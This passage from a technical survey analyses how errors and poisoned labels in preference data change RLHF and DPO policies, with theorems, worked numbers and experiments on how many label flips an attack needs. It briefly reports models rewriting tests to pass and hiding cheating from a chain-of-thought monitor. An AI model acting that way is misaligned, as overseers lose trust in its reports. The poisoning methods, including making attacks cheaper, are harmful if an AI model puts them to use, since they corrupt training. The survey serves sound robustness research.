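### At a tie

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu studies how the optimal policy depends on the reward. Xu proves that the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward when each state has a single best action and still has one under every sufficiently similar reward. If the set of actions is finite, the best action cannot change continuously from one to another, so small enough errors in the reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. The action-gap condition specifies how small is enough.

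When several actions tie for the highest Q-value, a small change in the reward can cause a large change in the optimal policy. Xu's proof adds a small amount h to the Q-value of one tied action, then works backwards to a reward that would produce the new Q-values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)h, yet it makes that action the only best one, however small h is. A policy that chose a different tied action must switch to it. A policy that chose equally among m tied actions must put all its probability on that one, which is an ℓ1 change of 2(m − 1)/m. With ten tied actions, the change is 1.8 out of a possible 2.

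Such a switch does not reduce the return under r, because both actions were optimal, but it can do harm if r leaves out something that matters. Suppose r depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a sound derivation and a fabricated one can receive the same reward. A tiny label error can then move the policy from the sound derivation to the fabricated one. The loss under the true objective may be large, and the 2δ/(1 − γ) bound does not limit it because the bound applies only to r. Xu proves a related result for a training reward that lacks one component of the true reward. If the trained policy reaches a state where another equally rewarded action has an advantage on the missing component, the policy is strictly suboptimal for the true reward.

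These theorems are about exact optimal policies. Xu also uses them to explain published failures, but with much weaker support. OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed, and attempts to cheat by modifying the tests rose to nearly 80%. In related work, researchers penalised an agent when a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning, and the agent kept cheating while its reasoning looked innocent. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies but acknowledges that nobody knows how large the change in reward was. The size matters because a large change in reward can produce a large change in behaviour even when there are no ties and the policy responds smoothly.

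Wen and colleagues also found in 2024 that preference training raised the scores human evaluators gave by 9.4 points while actual correctness fell by 1.8. This is evidence that the reward was wrong, but showing a discontinuity in how the policy depends on the reward would require comparing policies trained on two nearly identical rewards.

Xu attempted that comparison, training a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images with separate rewards for safety, human values and general quality. Two runs differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, and the resulting models performed quite differently on safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts in a third run also had a large effect. But Xu doesn't say how much the modified reward model's scores changed. Xu also notes that training noise makes runs vary, so some of the difference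 could have arisen without any change in reward. Xu acknowledges that the theory hasn't been systematically validated by experiment.

### What the penalty does

The penalty on leaving the reference policy keeps small changes in the reward from causing abrupt changes in the trained policy. When a model gives one response per prompt, the closed-form solution weights each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β), so the trained policy varies smoothly with r.

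To find how steep the slope is, move the reward gradually from r to r̃. Write e(y) = r̃(x, y) − r(x, y) for the error on each response to a prompt, and let π_t be the policy trained on r + t·e, with t running from 0 to 1. Differentiating the closed form gives

dπ_t(y)/dt = π_t(y) · (e(y) − ē_t)/β,

where ē_t is the average of e(y) under π_t. Summing the absolute values over all responses gives 1/β times the average distance of e(y) from its own mean. That average distance is at most the standard deviation of e(y), which is at most δ because every error lies between −δ and δ. The policy's speed along the path therefore never exceeds δ/β, and over the whole path

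Σ |π̃(y|x) − π(y|x)| ≤ δ/β.

Xu proves this inequality for a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a penalty with a uniform reference policy. Any other reference policy adds the same β log π_ref to both rewards, so it doesn't change the difference between them and the bound still holds. Over many steps, Xu's bound becomes δ/(β(1 − γ)).

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B each half the time and β = 0.1. The trained policy's odds of producing A rather than B are then exp(reward gap/0.1), so gaps of 0.847, 0.405 and 0 give odds of about 4,784, 58 and 1. These odds equal the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 here. The table shows how often the trained policy produces A after an attacker flips labels that favoured A.

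| Labels flipped | Votes for A and B | Reward gap | A at β = 1 | A at β = 0.1 | A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70–30 | 0.847 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 60–40 | 0.405 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 19 | 51–49 | 0.040 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 50–50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | 49–51 | −0.040 | 49% | 40.1% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 40–60 | −0.405 | 40% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |

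At β = 0.1, the first ten flips barely change the policy, but the next ten lower A's probability from 98% to 50%. The policy is insensitive to flips while the reward gap is many times larger than β, and most sensitive at the tie. At β = 0.01, going from 19 flips to 21 lowers A's probability from 98% to 2%. The change is still continuous, but two labels out of 100 have reversed the model's behaviour. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the vote shares, and no single label matters much.

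The bound is accurate near the tie but nearly useless far from it. Because only reward gaps affect the policy, an error in the gap can be split equally between A and B, which makes δ half the change in the gap. At β = 0.1, the bound on the ℓ1 distance between the policies at 20 and 21 flips is 0.20, and the actual distance is 0.197. Over the first ten flips, the bound is 2.2, which exceeds the maximum possible distance of 2, while the actual distance is 0.03.

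In general, the bound is informative only when δ is less than 2β. Xu's experiment used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. If that were the value of β, an error of 0.002 would make the bound vacuous. In theory, the penalty makes the policy change continuously with the reward, but with a penalty that weak, a rapid continuous change would be hard to distinguish from a sudden jump.

The penalty also links the policy's loss to how far the policy moves. When both policies come from the closed form, the corrupted policy's shortfall from the clean policy on the penalised objective, scored with the clean reward r, is exactly β · KL(π̃ ‖ π). With 20 flips and β = 0.1, the shortfall is 0.35, because average reward falls by 0.42 while the penalty falls by only 0.07, to zero, as the policy no longer departs from the reference policy. The same path from r to r̃ shows that the shortfall is at most δ²/(2β).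 For δ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.002, compared with 0.04 from the add-and-subtract argument. Small errors therefore reduce the objective very little when β is much larger than δ.

However, a large β also lowers the average reward when the labels are clean. With β = 1, the policy still produces B 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 lower than if it always produced A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes practical RLHF as a compromise in which the policy should move enough to improve but stay in the region where the reward model is reliable.

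### From average error to largest error

All of these bounds use δ, the largest error on any response, however unlikely that response is. Fitting a reward model controls only its average error on the labelled data, which is a weaker constraint. A reward model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of response, because rare responses contribute little to the average.

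An average error can still bound the loss if the policy's responses resemble the labelled ones. For the one-response case, let μ(y|x) be the probability of response y in the distribution that supplied the labelled responses to prompt x. Fix the arbitrary constant in the reward for each prompt, and let ē be the average of |r̃ − r| under μ. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses.

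No response counts more than C(π) times as much in the policy's average as it does in the data's average, so the average error on the policy's own responses is at most C(π) · ē. Putting this into the add-and-subtract argument replaces the loss bound of 2δ with

(C(π*) + C(π̃)) · ē.

The data need to cover the responses of both π* and π̃. If responses that π* produces are rare in the data, the reward model may score them too low, and training will then miss them. The reward model may also have scored π̃'s responses too high if they are rare in the data, and this may be why π̃ learned to produce them.

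Suppose developers sample the labelled responses from the reference policy, as is usual, and one response has a probability of 0.001. Clean labels put its reward 1 below all the others, which are equally good. Flipped labels put it 1 above them. The error is 2 on one response in a thousand, so ē is only 0.002. The effect on the trained policy depends on β:

| β | How often the policy produces the bad response | C(π̃) | Clean reward lost compared with never producing it |
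|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 | 0.0027 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 957 | 0.957 |

With the same labels and the same average error, harder optimisation makes the loss about 350 times larger. The penalty limits how far the policy can concentrate on poorly covered responses, but this limit loosens exponentially as β falls. When μ is the reference policy, the closed form implies that C(π̃) is at most exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest fitted rewards for a prompt. For R = 1, this bound is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, although C can never exceed 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response, which here is 1,000. If the policy can produce a response that the data distribution never produces, C is infinite and the average error does not bound the loss.

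The ratio is too pessimistic for text, where almost every response is unique. A reward model can still score an unseen response well if its features appeared often enough in other comparisons, so theorists usually measure coverage in terms of features. For a linear reward, let Σ be the average of vvᵀ from the earlier curvature bound, where v is a comparison's feature difference. If two other responses differ by w, the error in their reward gap is at most

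√(wᵀΣ⁻¹w) × (root-mean-square gap error on the labelled comparisons).

The square root on the left acts as a coverage coefficient. In the earlier dataset, 20 of the 10,000 comparisons concerned admitting uncertainty and the rest concerned clarity. Six flipped labels moved the weight on admitting uncertainty by 1.30, but the root-mean-square gap error over the whole dataset was only 0.058. For two responses that differ only in admitting uncertainty, the coefficient is √500, or about 22.4, and multiplying it by 0.058 gives the actual error of 1.30. For two that differ only in clarity, the coefficient is almost exactly 1.

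Mandal and colleagues use the same matrix of feature differences in their guarantees for training on corrupted data, which depend heavily on the coverage assumption. Under uniform coverage, their strongest assumption, the bound on suboptimality is nearly proportional to the corrupted fraction ε. Under a weaker assumption, it grows with the fourth root of ε. A different algorithm, with a different coverage assumption, improves this to the square root. For ε = 0.01, the fourth root is 0.32 and the square root is 0.1, and the bounds multiply these by factors that grow with the number of features and the length of the task.

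## How many corrupted labels are enough

### From flips to behaviour

Two bounds combine into a limit on what K flips can do to a policy. Take a linear reward in which no response's features have length greater than 1, and let m be the curvature of the total loss in its weakest direction. K flips move the reward weights by at most 2K/m, so no response's reward changes by more than that. A change of at most δ in every reward moves the policy by at most δ/β in ℓ1 distance. For every prompt, therefore,

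Σ |π̃(y|x) − π(y|x)| ≤ 2K/(mβ).

The same limit holds for log-linear DPO if m excludes the factor β² in DPO's curvature. Each flip shifts the gradient β times as much and the loss curves β² times as sharply, so a factor of 1/β remains.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, p(1 − p) is at least 0.2 for each of them, and the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the average of vvᵀ is 0.01. Then m = 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 200, and with β = 0.1 the bound is K/10. This guarantees that the policy moves by at most 0.1 only if at most one label is flipped. At 20 flips the bound reaches 2, which is uninformative because no two policies can be further apart than that.

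One wrong label in 100,000 would move the policy by 0.1 only if several unlikely conditions held at once. The flipped comparison would need a feature difference of length 2 that lies entirely in the weakest direction. At most 250 comparisons can meet this condition, because each adds 4 to the sum of squared differences in that direction, and that sum is only 1,000 over the whole dataset. The affected prompt would also need responses at opposite extremes of the same direction, and the clean policy would have to give those responses nearly equal probability.

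A more typical flip has a much smaller effect. For example, a comparison might have a feature difference of length 1, in a direction where the average squared difference is 0.25. If the features are uncorrelated, flipping its label moves the weights by roughly 1/(100,000 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.0002 and the policy by at most about 0.002. This is a fiftieth of the bound, which is conservative because it has to hold for the worst comparison and the worst prompt.

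### Fractions and counts

Replacing m with its lower estimate n · c · λ_min, where c is the smallest p(1 − p), gives a bound of 2ε/(c · λ_min · β). This bound depends on the fraction of corrupted labels ε but not separately on n, so twice as many labels can be flipped in a dataset twice the size without raising the bound, provided that the new comparisons cover the feature directions in the same proportions as the old ones.

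In the simplest case, all n labels compare the same two responses, A and B. If a share p of the labels favours A, an attacker needs to flip n(p − ½) of them to produce a tie. With a 70 to 30 split, that is 20% of the labels, or 20 flips out of 100 labels and 2,000 out of 10,000.

Suppose a prompt has five labels, split four to one, and its responses share no features with anything else in the dataset. One flip leaves a majority of three to two, and two flips reverse it. Two are enough whether the dataset has a thousand labels or ten million, because no other label affects this reward gap. Unrelated labels leave m unchanged, as the extra comparisons about clarity did in the earlier example.

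The effect of corruption depends on the corrupted share of the labels that inform a particular reward gap. The overall fraction is still a fair guide for random flips, since chance spreads them evenly. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 isolated prompts with five labels each, all split four to one. Flipping a random 1% of the labels (1,000) reverses the majority on about 12 prompts. An attacker who chooses which 1,000 labels to flip can reverse it on 500, because each reversal takes two flips.

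Real preference data lie between these cases. Most prompts share features with many others, so labels on one prompt help determine the rewards on the others. But some kinds of behaviour may appear in only a few comparisons.

### The flips that a chosen target requires

An attacker usually has a particular policy in mind. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of flips for reaching one in log-linear DPO.

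Let θ† be the parameters of the target policy, and let g† be the gradient of the clean DPO loss at θ†. The clean labels pull training away from the target with a force g†, and training on attacked labels settles at θ† only if the flips cancel it. Each flip shifts the gradient by βv, which has length at most 2β, so K flips together supply at most 2βK. The attacker therefore needs

K ≥ ‖g†‖/(2β).

If the attacker will accept a leftover gradient of length η, the numerator becomes ‖g†‖ − η.

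We can check the formula on the 100 labels split 70 to 30. Suppose A has a single feature with value 1, B has the value −1, and the reference policy produces them equally often. The features differ by 2, so if the target is a tie, the clean gradient at the target is 2β(50 − 70) = −40β. The formula gives 40β/2β = 20 flips, exactly the number needed for a tie. If the feature values are ½ and −½ instead, the formula gives only 10, half the true number, because it calculates the effect of each flip from the greatest length the features could have.

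Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. But if the attacker fixes the target policy instead of the gradient, g† also changes with β, and a smaller β can reduce the number of flips needed. Suppose the attacker wants the model to produce B 90% of the time, which requires a fitted reward gap of 2.2β in B's favour. The attacker has to flip 60 of the 100 labels at β = 1, 26 at β = 0.1 and 21 at β = 0.01. The number falls because, when β is small, even a slight majority of labels for B makes the policy produce B almost every time.

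The minimum rises when flips push in different directions, since they then add up to less. Let B be the length of the largest shift that any flip produces. Let μ, the coherence, be the largest absolute cosine between the shifts of any two comparisons. Yang and colleagues prove that no K flips can bring the gradient at θ† to within η of zero if

(‖g†‖ − η)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

When μ = 0, the shifts are all at right angles to each other, so the sum of K shifts has length at most B√K. When μ = 1, the shifts may all point in the same direction, and their sum can then be as long as BK. For a target gradient of length 10, with B = 1 and η = 0, the attacker needs at least 100 flips if μ = 0 and at least 10 if μ = 1.

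The researchers measured μ on parts of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a public collection of preference labels. It was 0.807 in a random subset of 401 comparisons and 0.263 in a subset of the same size selected for low coherence. These values would raise the minimum in the example from 10 flips to 12 and 19 respectively. However, μ is a maximum over all pairs of comparisons, so a single near-identical pair pushes it close to 1 and removes most of this increase. A large dataset is likely to contain such a pair.

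A companion certificate replaces μ with the spectral norm of V, the matrix whose columns are the shifts. This norm is the most that V can stretch a vector of length 1. K flips cannot succeed if ‖g†‖ − η exceeds √K times the norm. In the example of 100 labels, the spectral certificate rules out a tie only for three flips or fewer, while the coherence certificate does so for up to 19, which is the best possible result.

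Each certificate covers only one target policy. Another policy might do as much harm with fewer label flips, so a developer would have to list the policies worth worrying about and check each one. Failing the test does not show that an attack exists, because the available shifts may not add up to −g†, however many the attacker uses.

Yang and colleagues state that determining whether a given number of flipped labels is enough to change the learned policy is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. The problem resembles picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. NP-hardness describes the worst instances, so it gives a developer little protection on ordinary ones. On one set of 50 comparisons, a heuristic found a successful set of flips in about 0.14 milliseconds.

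That test came from a series on the Stanford data. The researchers took 20,000 comparisons, computed 768 features for each response with a small frozen language model, and trained a log-linear policy by DPO with β = 1. They then drew small subsets, picked some labels at random, and defined the target as the result of flipping those labels. They tested whether their methods could recover the hidden flips.

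With 50 comparisons and seven hidden flips, two different methods recovered all seven. Retraining on the attacked subset, with 14% of its labels flipped, moved the policy 0.224 from the clean policy in ℓ1 distance, about a ninth of the maximum of 2. On the subsets of 401 comparisons with ten hidden flips, the heuristic recovered more flips when coherence was low.

Every target in these tests was reachable by construction, so the tests do not measure how many flips a harmful policy would require, or whether flipping labels in the data could produce one at all. The distance between trained policies is also weak evidence of whether a method found the right flips. In some settings, a method missed most of the hidden flips, yet retraining produced a policy nearly as close to the target as before. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small subsets, on which different sets of flips can lead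 to similar policies.

### Fewer flips for the same reward

An attacker who already has a working set of flips may be able to replace it with a smaller one, and Kusaka and colleagues calculate how much smaller. In their main theory, they assume that features are fixed and that the label for comparison i is q_i, the share of annotators who prefer the first response. The attacker can change each q_i by any amount that keeps it between 0 and 1, and the size of an attack is the total change over all comparisons.

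Here let v_i be the features of the first response minus those of the second. Training a linear reward with weights θ stops where

Σ v_i (q_i − σ(θ·v_i)) = 0.

The labels enter this equation only through the sum Σ q_i v_i, a vector of d numbers, one per feature. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore lead to the same reward. When there are many more comparisons than features, much of the relabelling in an attack can have no net effect on the sum, and the attacker can leave it out.

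Suppose 100 people label each of three comparisons. The first response is one unit clearer in the first comparison, one unit longer in the second, and both in the third. An attacker flips 20 labels against the clearer response in the first comparison and 20 against the longer response in the second. Flipping 20 labels against the first response in the third comparison changes the sum by the same amount, so it produces the same reward with half as many flipped labels.

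To find the minimum in general, write Δ for the vector of changes in the shares. Kusaka and colleagues' argument splits Δ into a part that affects the sum and a part that does not. The part that matters is PΔ, the orthogonal projection of Δ onto a space of at most d dimensions, namely the patterns of change across comparisons that some weighted combination of features can reproduce. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the cost of obtaining the same reward is at least

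(sum of the squared entries of PΔ) / (largest absolute entry of PΔ).

In the example, Δ is (−0.2, −0.2, 0) and PΔ is about (−0.067, −0.067, −0.133). The squares of PΔ's entries sum to 0.0267, and dividing by 0.133 gives 0.2, or 20 labels out of 100. The smaller attack therefore changes the fewest labels possible. Whole flips are a special case of changes in shares, so the lower bound applies to them too.

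Applying PΔ in place of Δ gives an upper bound on the size of the attack needed. In the example, this attack has size 0.267, equivalent to about 27 flips. It works only if every share stays between 0 and 1. If some do not, the theorem uses a mixture of PΔ and the original attack that keeps them in that range. When each comparison has a single label, every share starts and ends at 0 or 1. The mixture may then have to consist entirely of the original attack, so the theorem does not guarantee a smaller one.

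A rough calculation shows why attacks need less total label change when there are few features. If an attacker flips K single labels at random in a dataset with random features, the squared entries of Δ add up to K, and the projection keeps about d/n of that total, or Kd/n. Because the projected vector has n entries, their absolute values add up to at most about √(Kd). With 100 features and 10,000 flips, the total change is at most about 1,000 instead of 10,000, as long as the shares stay valid. This reduction should appear once K is larger than d, which happens at a fixed flip rate as the dataset grows.

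Kusaka and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with random features. With about 10% of labels flipped, the attack required less label corruption once there were roughly five or more comparisons per feature. The calculated minimum lay between the lower bound and the amount of corruption required for PΔ, and these two values differed by a factor of three to four. Rounding the shares back to whole labels reduced accuracy somewhat. With one label per comparison and a large dataset, the reward model's predicted preferences differed from those under the original attack by about a tenth of the change that attack had caused.

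The researchers then tried the method on language models. They started from RLHFPoison, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, which flips labels to make a model write longer answers. Here it flipped 5% of the labels. They computed a version that flips fewer labels and trained three models by DPO with β = 0.1. Training changed all the weights, although the calculation had assumed fixed features. The table gives the average increase in answer length relative to a model trained on clean labels.

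| Dataset and comparisons | Model and features | Labels flipped in cheaper attack | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-7b, 4,096 | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-13b, 5,120 | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
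| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-7b, 4,096 | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-13b, 5,120 | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

On both datasets, the saving shrinks as the number of features grows, and it is larger for every model on the larger dataset. A third dataset had only 3,820 comparisons. Its training set had fewer comparisons than the models had features, and the method saved nothing.

The evidence that the attack with fewer flips works as well as the original is less convincing. On HH-RLHF, cutting the flips by 30% halved the effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The Llama models also wrote shorter answers than under the original attack, though by less than one standard error of the original result. The original attack was not run at the reduced flip rate, so the experiment cannot show whether using the calculation worked better than simply flipping fewer labels.

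Kusaka and colleagues also prove that if one set of features can express everything that another can, reproducing a given reward with the richer set takes at least as many flipped labels. They take this to mean that more features make a model more robust to flips, which is right only for a fixed target. Extra features also let the reward model express new targets, including rewards that change on only one prompt, and the prompt with five labels shows that such a target can take few flips.

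The guarantee is much weaker when training also adapts the features. In the worst case, the attacker has to preserve only one weighted sum instead of d of them, and may need to corrupt far fewer labels. Kusaka and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic to use as an estimate. It counts an attack as successful if the target reward is among those that fit the labels best, even if training would produce a different one.

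### Adding comparisons instead

Adding a comparison gives an attacker less influence over the reward model than flipping one. A flip shifts the gradient by the full feature difference v, while a new comparison contributes only (1 − σ(w·v))v when the weights are w. The contribution shrinks as the reward model assigns the new label a higher probability.

Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds K comparisons, with any feature differences they choose, to a clean set of n₀. Suppose the attacker wants the reward weights to be w. An added comparison with a reward gap of x under w pulls the weights towards w with strength x/(1 + e^x), measured along w. This strength is largest at x ≈ 1.28, where it equals 0.278. The pull is weak at much smaller gaps because the feature difference is too small, and at much larger gaps because w already predicts the label.

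At the target weights w, the gradient from the added comparisons must cancel g(w), the gradient of the clean loss. This requires at least w·g(w)/0.278 additions. In the earlier example, the pair has 70 labels for A and 30 for B, and its features differ by 1. If the attacker wants the reward that a 30 to 70 split would produce, the target weight is −0.847 and the clean gradient there is 30 − 70 = −40. Their product is 33.9, so the attacker must add at least 122 comparisons. Flipping 40 labels would have the same effect. Adding votes for B on the original pair, instead of inventing a new pair, would take 134.

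For regularised RLHF with one response per prompt, Nika and colleagues prove that some number of additions no greater than

(λ‖w‖² + 2n₀‖w‖)/0.278, rounded up,

is enough. Here w is a set of reward weights that produces the target policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on the size of the weights. In the example this gives 609 if λ is negligible, five times the number that the attacker needs.

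The bound grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset because its derivation assumes that every clean comparison counts against the target as strongly as possible. If the clean labels had already favoured B by 70 to 30, the attacker would need no additions, but the formula would still give 609. Nika and colleagues note that an attacker may need nothing if the clean data already lead to the target. Another of their bounds for RLHF increases as the clean comparisons cover the features less well, even though poorly covered features are the easiest to attack. These theorems give a number of additions that will suffice for an attack, so a developer cannot treat that number as the minimum an attack requires.

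Yang and colleagues later described the result in their introduction as showing that the number of additions an attacker needs scales linearly with the size of the original dataset. In their appendix, they say more cautiously that a large number may be needed. Linear scaling holds for some targets. With 10,000 labels split 70 to 30, reversing the split takes about 12,200 additions, a hundred times as many as with 100 labels. Linear scaling fails when only a few clean comparisons bear on the targeted reward gap, because adding unrelated data does not make those comparisons harder to outweigh.

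For log-linear DPO, Nika and colleagues prove both an upper bound, which again grows with n₀, and a lower bound. The lower bound comes from a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance between the policy's parameters and those of the reference policy. If the target lies at distance D from the reference, the penalty pulls back with a strength of λD², again measured along the line between them. Each comparison can offset at most 0.278 of this. Training cannot settle at the target unless the whole dataset, clean and added, contains at least λD²/0.278 comparisons. Subtracting the clean ones leaves

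K ≥ λD²/0.278 − n₀,

apart from rounding and any tolerance around the target. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the total is 360. An attacker facing 100 clean comparisons must add at least 260. Facing 360 or more, the attacker may need none as far as this bound can show, because the derivation allows every clean comparison to help the attack. With 100,000 clean comparisons the bound says nothing unless D is above 167. The authors acknowledge that it can become vacuous, and they assume that the target is far from the reference or that the clean dataset is small. If the attacker writes the entire dataset, the lower bound is also achievable, so in that case the count is essentially exact.

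Nika and colleagues compare the two training methods by dividing the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. They conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. The paper contains no experiments, and the ratio is not very informative for realistic datasets. With 10,000 clean comparisons, λ = 1, β = 0.1 and the same features for rewards and policies, the ratio exceeds 1 only if D is above about 2,000. Below that, the theorem does not show that DPO is harder to attack.

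A simpler explanation for the difference is that the same λ gives DPO a stronger penalty when β is below 1. With shared linear features and exact optimisation, reward weights w lead to policy parameters that differ from the reference policy's by w/β. RLHF penalises ½λ‖w‖² and DPO penalises ½λ‖w/β‖², but the two procedures are otherwise the same. At β = 0.1, DPO's penalty is 100 times as strong, so an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs 100 times as many comparisons, whatever the distance to the target. If the developer multiplies λ by β² for DPO, the two methods produce the same policy from the same labels and are equally easy to attack. In this setting, the protection comes from the stronger penalty on the parameters, which would also limit what the policy learns from clean labels.

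## What happens to trained models when labels are corrupted

The theory so far deals mostly with linear rewards and worst cases. Experiments on language models give a better idea of how much damage to expect in practice, although many train only a reward model and not a policy. Some experiments reverse labels at random, some concentrate the errors on comparisons between similarly good responses, and others use errors designed to produce a particular behaviour.

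### Random flips

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot response pairs that annotators compared for helpfulness or harmlessness, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. Wu ran each condition five times with DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and three times with Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters).

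Wu tracked two measures. The mean margin is the reward of the response that annotators chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, averaged over the test pairs. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. A curve fitted to the results shows DeBERTa losing half its mean margin at 16.3% flips and Gemma at 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy held up much better:

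| Labels flipped at random | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

At 50% flips the labels carry no information, and accuracy is down to chance.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward gap, and random flips shrink gaps long before they reverse them, as the shrinkage formula predicts. But the fall in accuracy understates how many rankings changed. With 10% flips, DeBERTa ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. These were presumably close calls, on which the clean model did little better than chance. With 30% flips, 20.4% of pairs changed order.

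In the closed-form solution for the policy, halving every reward gap has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so if random flips did nothing else, a developer could undo them by halving β. The lasting damage comes from pairs of responses whose reward order changes, and from whatever the reward model relies on once the labels become less informative. In Wu's experiment, it relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% flips. At 50% flips, the rank correlation was 0.39, so even a reward model trained on random labels tended to score longer responses higher.

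The two halfway points also depend on more than the labels. If a reward model matched every preference probability exactly, the shrinkage formula implies that its mean margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, at the latest, but Gemma's halfway point is 32.6%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the two networks also differed in design and learning rate, so size may not explain the difference.

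All of these flips were added to data that already contained errors. Wu cites 63% agreement between annotators and the dataset's own researchers, and estimates from this, without showing the calculation, that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noisy. If every comparison had one right answer and the annotators and researchers erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. Some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, so neither figure is reliable.

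Developers could detect the corruption by comparing their reward model with one known to be clean. A statistical test on five models per condition detected corruption even when only 10% of labels were flipped, and a test comparing one corrupted model with one clean model did so 64% of the time. A developer with a single dataset of unknown quality does not have the clean model that both tests need.

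### Reversed labels and replaced labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, but simulated careless annotators by replacing some ratings with random ones instead of reversing them. Annotators had rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. Each replacement was drawn at random from the seven values. Three of those values favour each response, so a replacement reverses a preference three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the ratings reverses about 11% of the preferences and turns another 4% into ties.

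The percentages in the two studies therefore mean different things. Replacing a share q of the labels at random weakens the average signal as much as flipping a share q/2, as with the coin tosses in the ranking experiment. Afsharrad and colleagues' 50% condition is thus comparable to flipping 25% of the labels, which is closer to Wu's 20% and 30% conditions than to Wu's 50%.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained as a reward model on HelpSteer2, a public dataset with seven-point ratings, using a loss designed for graded ratings. It was then tested on two public benchmarks for reward models.

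| Ratings replaced | Equivalent share flipped | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline. That is true of RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by almost four points. The scores for individual categories are erratic. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model trained entirely on random ratings scored 0.668, while the model with half its ratings intact scored 0.619. Differences of a few points may therefore be training noise.

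In another test, the researchers moved ratings one step up or down the scale. Even when they moved every rating, the RewardBench score was 0.846, about the same as with clean data. The model therefore tolerates errors in the recorded strength of a preference. The test provides little evidence about labels that favor the wrong response, because a single step can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

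### Choosing responses with a corrupted reward model

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether corrupted rewards lead to worse responses. In this method, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts with Gemma-3n-E4B. Each corrupted reward model then picked from up to 64 responses per prompt, and Wu scored the picks with the clean reward model.

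Responses selected by a clean reward model scored 0.335 higher than unselected ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means an annotator would prefer the selected response about 58% of the time. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero when 50% of labels were flipped. Yet the scores that each corrupted reward model assigned to its selected responses rose as N grew, which Wu calls an "illusion of optimization". This would happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of two.

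This test scores responses with the clean reward model, so it measures how far corruption moves the choices away from those that clean labels would have led to. It can't show whether the responses got worse under the true objective, which the HH-RLHF labels may not reflect accurately. The clean reward model also has an advantage as a selector, because its choices are scored by either the same model or a nearly identical one.

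Best-of-N also optimizes the reward much less strongly than training can. It never makes a response more than N times as likely as before, so with N = 64 the coverage coefficient is at most 64. A policy trained with a small β can reach a much higher value. Wu acknowledges that the study has no full reinforcement learning stage.

### Errors on close calls

Real labeling mistakes tend to cluster on close calls. Wu imitated this by flipping the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest margins, then compared the result with flipping the 30% with the largest. For both networks, flipping the close calls nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clear cases left it largely intact. Flipping the close calls changed how DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear cases and 20% for a random 30%.

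Wu's explanation is that close calls supply most of the learning signal. In Bradley-Terry training, a correctly labelled clear case does have little influence, because the model already predicts its label. But reversing that label makes it strongly contradict the model's prediction, so the comparison causes a large update in the wrong direction.

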